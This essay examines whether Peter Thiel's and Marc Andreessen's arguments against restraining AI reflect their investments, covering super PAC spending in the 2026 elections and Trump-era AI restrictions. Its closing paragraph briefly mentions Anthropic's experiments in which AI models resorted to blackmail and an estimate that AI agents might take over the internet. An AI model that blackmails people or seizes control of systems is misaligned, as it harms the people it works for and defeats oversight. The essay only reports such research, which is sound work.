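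Leo's claim that no machine can replace humanity is stronger as a statement about value than as a prediction, which looks risky because AI keeps acquiring abilities that people used to think were uniquely human. But if people's worth is a gift from God, nothing a machine can do reduces it. Readers who don't believe in God need another basis for this, and Immanuel Kant offered one in 1785. He argued that persons have a dignity rather than a price, so no equivalent can replace them.

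Thiel is closer to Leo than his attacks on the pope suggest. Both are Christians who believe that death will be overcome, and neither thinks humanity is in its final form. The fourth-century bishop Athanasius wrote that God became man so that man might become god, so Thiel's wish for a complete transformation has respectable Christian precedent. Thiel and Leo differ mainly over whether people should try to bring it about with technology. Benedict XVI, whom Thiel has studied closely, wrote in a 2007 encyclical that living our present kind of life forever would seem more like a curse than a gift. Thiel's answer is to change the kind of life, but a Christian can reasonably doubt that a biotech company will achieve that.

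### Turning the charge around

Andreessen thinks his opponents are the anti-humanists. He complains of a "demoralization campaign" directed "against technology and against life". He names "deceleration, de-growth, depopulation" as an enemy and calls it a nihilistic wish for "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death". Thiel made a calmer version of the argument in *Against Edenism*. He wrote that the Neolithic Earth could comfortably support about 10 million people, whereas the next century's Earth will have 10 billion. Going back would therefore mean a world without 999 of every 1,000 people.

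Some people do fit the description. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks everyone to stop having children so that other species can recover. Fear of overpopulation has also led to cruelty. Paul Ehrlich, who lost the bet about metal prices to Julian Simon, suggested in 1968 that the United States should have helped India sterilize all men with three or more children. In 1976 Indian officials sterilized about six million men, many of them under threat. Supporters of that programme thought they were preventing famine, so good intentions are not much of a defence. Andreessen is right to judge such movements by what they do to people.

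But he treats support for fewer births, less energy use and slower AI as a single position. Someone who wants fewer births need not want less energy use, and someone who wants slower AI may want plenty of births and energy. Most advocates of degrowth want rich countries to use less energy and material while poor countries keep growing. Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimated in 2020 that 10 billion people could live comfortably in 2050, with decent homes, health care and schooling, on less than half the energy the world was using at the time. Their model assumes very efficient technology and far more equality than any government has achieved, so it may well be unrealistic.

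The charge of anti-humanism is even weaker against those who want to slow AI. Amodei wants a slower pace because he fears AI could do enormous harm, and he hopes it will cure most diseases. Yudkowsky, whom Thiel treats as an enemy of all science, is a transhumanist who has written for years that death is an evil and that people should abolish it. He wants to stop development of the most powerful AI because he expects it to kill everyone. Sutton, who is relaxed about humanity handing its power to AI, warns against "centralized control based on fear/safety", much as Thiel and Andreessen do.

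## Whether the arguments serve their authors' interests

Thiel and Andreessen both make money from technologies they say nobody should restrain, and some critics conclude that their philosophy is really advocacy for their own investments. In the October 2026 podcast episode *The Self-Interested Case for Techno-Optimism*, Strom-Olsen finds a suspicious "alignment" in Andreessen's manifesto between saving the world and "corporate self-enrichment".

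The charge combines three claims:

1. Both men would profit if governments left AI alone.
2. That is why they believe what they do.
3. So their arguments are unsound.

Thiel's and Andreessen's arguments could be sound even if both men profited from them and made them for that reason. Seat-belt makers gained when governments required belts in every car, and tobacco companies gained when people thought smoking was harmless. People learned from crash records and cancer statistics that the seat-belt makers were right and the tobacco companies were wrong.

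A person's interests matter more when the public has to take their word for something. Suppose a new AI model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. An independent tester calls safe models safe 90 percent of the time and dangerous ones safe 20 percent of the time. If she calls this one safe, the chance that it is safe rises from 50 to 82 percent. An investor in the company calls safe models safe 99 percent of the time and dangerous ones safe 95 percent of the time, so his word raises the chance only to 51 percent. His shares are a reason to ignore his opinion, but not to believe the opposite.

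Anybody can check much of what Thiel and Andreessen say without knowing what either man owns. For example, readers can check whether productivity growth fell after 1970, or whether comparative advantage guarantees a living wage. Andreessen's assurance that AI will never have goals of its own depends more on his judgement, so his investments are a good reason to discount it.

### What Andreessen stands to gain

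Andreessen Horowitz raised about $15 billion for new funds in January 2026. It has invested in OpenAI and in Elon Musk's AI company, and has raised more than $7 billion for cryptocurrency investments since 2018. Venture firms usually keep about a fifth of the profits on the money they invest, so Andreessen Horowitz's partners gain a lot if those companies do well.

The firm has never hidden this. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (July 2024) called bad government policy the biggest threat to startups, which they call Little Tech. They promised to support politicians who help startups and oppose those who don't, "regardless of party and regardless of their positions on other issues". They argued that big companies use politics to protect themselves from new competitors, and that this leads to stagnation and decline.

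Later that month they endorsed Donald Trump on a podcast. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes them complaining that they were "the largest crypto investors" in the world, yet the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which was suing crypto companies, had ignored at least half a dozen of their requests for a meeting. Trump had also told them over a three-hour dinner that AI was very scary but that America had to beat China.

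*The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), an article on the website of Andreessen's firm, says that a patchwork of state laws makes it harder for startups to compete with rich platforms. This argument has some merit. A legal bill of $1 million a year would take a tenth of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but a negligible share of Meta's. However, Andreessen has sat on Meta's board since 2008, and his firm profits from some large companies, including OpenAI, as well as from the startups that compete with them.

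### Leading the Future

The firm's largest political project is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reports that it started in August 2025 with a promise of $100 million for politicians friendly to AI. Its founders copied Fairshake, a crypto network that Andreessen Horowitz had also funded. According to The Argument, Fairshake ran ads against anyone who opposed cryptocurrency, or for their opponents, and this probably frightened many other candidates into silence.

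A rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main donors | Andreessen and Horowitz ($50 million together); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife ($25 million) | Anthropic (at least $20 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores, a New York candidate | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

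Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker of technology money in politics, lists $80.8 million raised by the network's committees. Andreessen and Horowitz supplied $50 million of that, or about 62 percent. The network gives higher totals, including $125 million for the second half of 2025 alone, according to NOTUS, but that figure includes affiliated nonprofits. The $50 million could be a good investment. If the firm keeps a fifth of its funds' profits, it would recover the money once lighter regulation added $250 million to those profits. That $250 million is less than 2 percent of what the firm raised in January.

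The network spent more opposing Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026, than it spent on any other target. The act is a poor example of a law that crushes startups, since its main duties fall on AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The firm could answer that startups build on the large models and would suffer if those models were delayed. But that is an argument for protecting big developers, and *The Little Tech Agenda* says that big companies strangle startups.

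Some of the ads against Bores attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use, and didn't mention the benefits of AI. Yet Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) names Joe Lonsdale, the Palantir co-founder who defended Thiel's Antichrist lectures, as one of the network's main funders. Lonsdale presumably doesn't think working at Palantir is shameful, so the ads suggest that the network cared more about beating Bores than about persuading anyone that technology should advance faster.

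Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, but Fortune (2026) reports that Lasher then promised to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation. The network became more cautious in the general election. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in late October that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article, adds that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

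The largest bet on a contested seat was the roughly $5 million that Leading the Future's committees spent to help Darline Graham, a Republican, in South Carolina's Senate race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network finished with just over $20 million left and that most of the Republicans whom either AI camp supported in close races lost.

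Fairshake did little better. It boasted of backing the winner in 86 of 93 races, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates.

Voters may have disliked data centres or the Republican party more than Andreessen's ideas, so these results are weak evidence about whether he is right. They count slightly against treating the manifesto as advocacy, because it quotes Nietzsche, insults people who want comfort and calls for 50 billion humans, none of which helps a candidate win a Senate seat. *The Little Tech Agenda*, which praises garages, jobs and the American military, reads much more like an attempt to win votes in Congress.

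### What Thiel stands to gain

Thiel's main interest is Palantir, which he co-founded in 2003 and whose board he chairs. The CIA's venture fund was an early investor. Palantir's revenue in 2025 was about $4.5 billion, and governments paid a little over half of it. In August 2025, the US Army signed an agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of the company's software over ten years. Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, has invested in OpenAI and in Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Founders Fund also helped lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic, although Anthropic's chief executive now wants to slow down.

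These interests don't all favour the same policy. Palantir could do very well in the world Thiel warns about, because AI laws often exempt armed forces, which are among its best customers, and a government that wanted to watch every data centre would need software to do it. If slower AI development helps Anthropic keep its lead, as some analysts suspect, Founders Fund would gain too.

Thiel's political giving has been large but irregular. He gave $1.25 million to help Trump in 2016, when most technology executives opposed him. In 2022 he gave about $15 million each to support the Senate campaigns of JD Vance and Blake Masters, his co-author on *Zero to One*. He then declined to fund Trump's 2024 campaign, and Citation Needed doesn't list him among the top donors to Leading the Future. Friends in government may have helped Palantir, but it also won large contracts under Obama and Biden.

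Thiel's most clearly self-interested donation was the $3 million he gave at the end of 2025 to a business group fighting a proposed one-time tax of 5 percent on Californian billionaires. The tax had nothing to do with AI, but it would have cost him more than $1 billion if the state had counted him as a resident.

### When beliefs and money conflict

When somebody's beliefs match his investments, the match doesn't show which came first. An investor who thinks AI will transform the world will naturally buy shares in AI companies, and then he has an interest in saying so. Andreessen was enthusiastic about technology when he was a student writing Mosaic, and Thiel complained about stagnation long before AI companies were worth much. Cases in which a person's beliefs conflict with his financial interests are more informative.

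Housing is the worst such case for Andreessen. In *It's Time to Build* (2020), he asked why the richest American cities built so few homes. When his own town of Atherton, California, considered allowing some blocks of flats and townhouses in 2022, he and his wife wrote to object that these would "MASSIVELY decrease our home values". He plainly put his interest ahead of his principle, but the letter doesn't make the essay's argument any weaker.

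His recent forecast about AI reflects better on him. People who have invested in AI usually gain when others expect enormous and rapid change, yet he told the San Francisco Fed in November that utopians would be disappointed. But a modest forecast also makes regulation seem less urgent.

Thiel has argued against his financial interests more often than Andreessen. He made his fortune in software but has spent fifteen years saying that software is not enough, and he told Ross Douthat that AI was probably only about as big as the internet. He seems to have meant it, since his hedge fund then sold its whole stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, worth around $100 million, in the third quarter of 2025.

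The changes in Thiel's political theory are also hard to explain by money alone. He published *The Straussian Moment* when Palantir was a young company looking for customers in intelligence agencies. The essay called for more security and less freedom, which suited Palantir. He has since described financial surveillance as part of an "Antichrist-like system", although Palantir has become far more valuable and his shares would give him more reason to support surveillance.

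Thiel's self-interest seems to affect the exceptions he makes to his theory more than the theory itself. He is quick to see a future tyranny in tax treaties and proposals to inspect AI laboratories, but he dismissed Douthat's question about the surveillance tools his company sells.

### When Trump restricted AI

The best test of Andreessen came in 2026, when the president he had endorsed began to restrict AI. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* reports that Andreessen had said Biden's approach would bring a tyranny worse than any that twentieth-century communists and fascists had dreamed of. That approach included a voluntary agreement by OpenAI and Anthropic to let a government institute test their models.

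By May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give Trump's government early access to their models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* called the result "awfully similar" to the system under Biden. In June, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). His administration also imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from the public. OpenAI had to limit its next release to a small group of American companies.

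Mike Masnick, who runs the blog Techdirt, pointed out that this went much further than anything Biden had done, and said he had heard only "crickets" from Andreessen and Horowitz. He concluded that they had never cared about policy and had only wanted access to power. His main evidence is an interview in which the investor Jason Calacanis, asked why technology investors had been so angry with Biden, replied, "Because Biden didn't return their calls."

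This evidence is weaker than Masnick makes it sound. Calacanis was describing how people in business think, and he doesn't speak for Andreessen. The complaints in the 2024 podcast about meetings they never got support Masnick better, but anybody who wants to change a policy needs meetings with the people who make it, so someone who cared about the policy could make the same complaints.

Techdirt also quotes a milder explanation from Dean Ball, who wrote Trump's original AI policy. Ball thinks AI has become so capable that some of the old fears are coming true. Horowitz said in 2024 that "when things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them", so he and Andreessen could have supported the restrictions without contradicting that remark. But they would have had to admit that the most powerful models are dangerous enough for a government to hold back, whereas Andreessen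 had argued in 2023 that existing laws and AI-assisted defences could deal with misuse.

Andreessen did comment in June, when he posted a long satire on X mocking the arguments for and against regulating AI, according to Coinlive. In July his firm published an interview, *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), in which Horowitz defends open-source models against a growing push to restrict them and worries about a few laboratories dominating the industry. That position fits both the firm's investments and what it has long said, including its slogan in a 2025 a16z podcast, "Regulate use, not development". Techdirt notes that the government's review would reportedly leave out open models, and the export controls fell hardest on Anthropic, which funds the rival political network.

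They may have complained in private. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reported in February that senior White House officials regularly called the firm before any other outsider when they considered moves on AI. The administration lifted the export controls after about two weeks, although Fortune (2026) described what remained as essentially a licensing system. In September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarized his request to them as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) reported that venture capitalists in San Francisco were delighted. Outsiders can't tell how much of this the firm brought about.

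Still, someone who thinks government control of AI is tyranny should object when either party tries it, and at least as loudly when the control is stricter. The episode is good evidence that loyalty or interest affects which restrictions Andreessen attacks in public, but it doesn't weaken his argument that slowing AI causes deaths. If that argument is right, it also applies to Trump's controls, and Masnick could have used it against them.

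### The same charge against the other side

Andreessen and Horowitz reply that people profit from regulation too. Andreessen calls such people "bootleggers," one of the two groups in his theory about who supports AI laws, and *The Little Tech Agenda* applies the idea to every industry in which large companies have shaped the rules. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, reports a related complaint from David Sacks, Thiel's old friend and then Trump's adviser on AI. In March, Sacks wrote in response to a clip of Andreessen criticizing Biden that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic.

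Supporters of AI regulation also have interests at stake. Anthropic would gain if strict rules slowed its competitors more than itself, and in New York the supporters of regulation outspent Leading the Future. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation has funded much of the research on AI risk, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Critics who mention Andreessen's shares but omit these facts are scrutinizing only one side's interests.

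But it is less clear that the interest explains the belief. In 2016, five years before he and his colleagues started Anthropic, Amodei co-wrote a paper on preventing accidents in AI systems. Bostrom was writing about existential risk in 2002, when hardly anyone could have made money from it. They deserve the same benefit of the doubt as Andreessen, who admired technology before it made him rich.

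Regulation has also been an unreliable way for Anthropic to make money. The first models that Trump's government forced off the public market were Anthropic's, and companies that hope to profit from regulation aren't usually the first to be harmed by it. In his newsletter *28 June 2026* (2026), Benedict Evans, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, laughed at Anthropic and safety activists for demanding restrictions for years and then objecting when they arrived. He thought the technology figures who had told people to vote for Trump could also be blamed. His mockery of Anthropic is a little unfair, since a company can want published rules and still object to a sudden ban.

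OpenAI also doesn't fit the theory of regulatory capture well. The theory predicts that the largest companies will pay for strict rules to keep out newcomers. It looked right in May 2023, when Sam Altman asked Congress to license the most powerful models. Andreessen published his essay about bootleggers the next month. Since then, OpenAI's president has become one of the biggest donors to the campaign against strict rules, alongside Andreessen. Leading AI companies now have money on both sides, so we can infer little about whether a law is good from an executive's support or opposition.

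It would be fair to discount Amodei's word as much as Andreessen's. Anthropic published the code for its blackmail experiments, so researchers with no stake in the company can repeat them. Outsiders have no comparable way to check Amodei's estimate that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.
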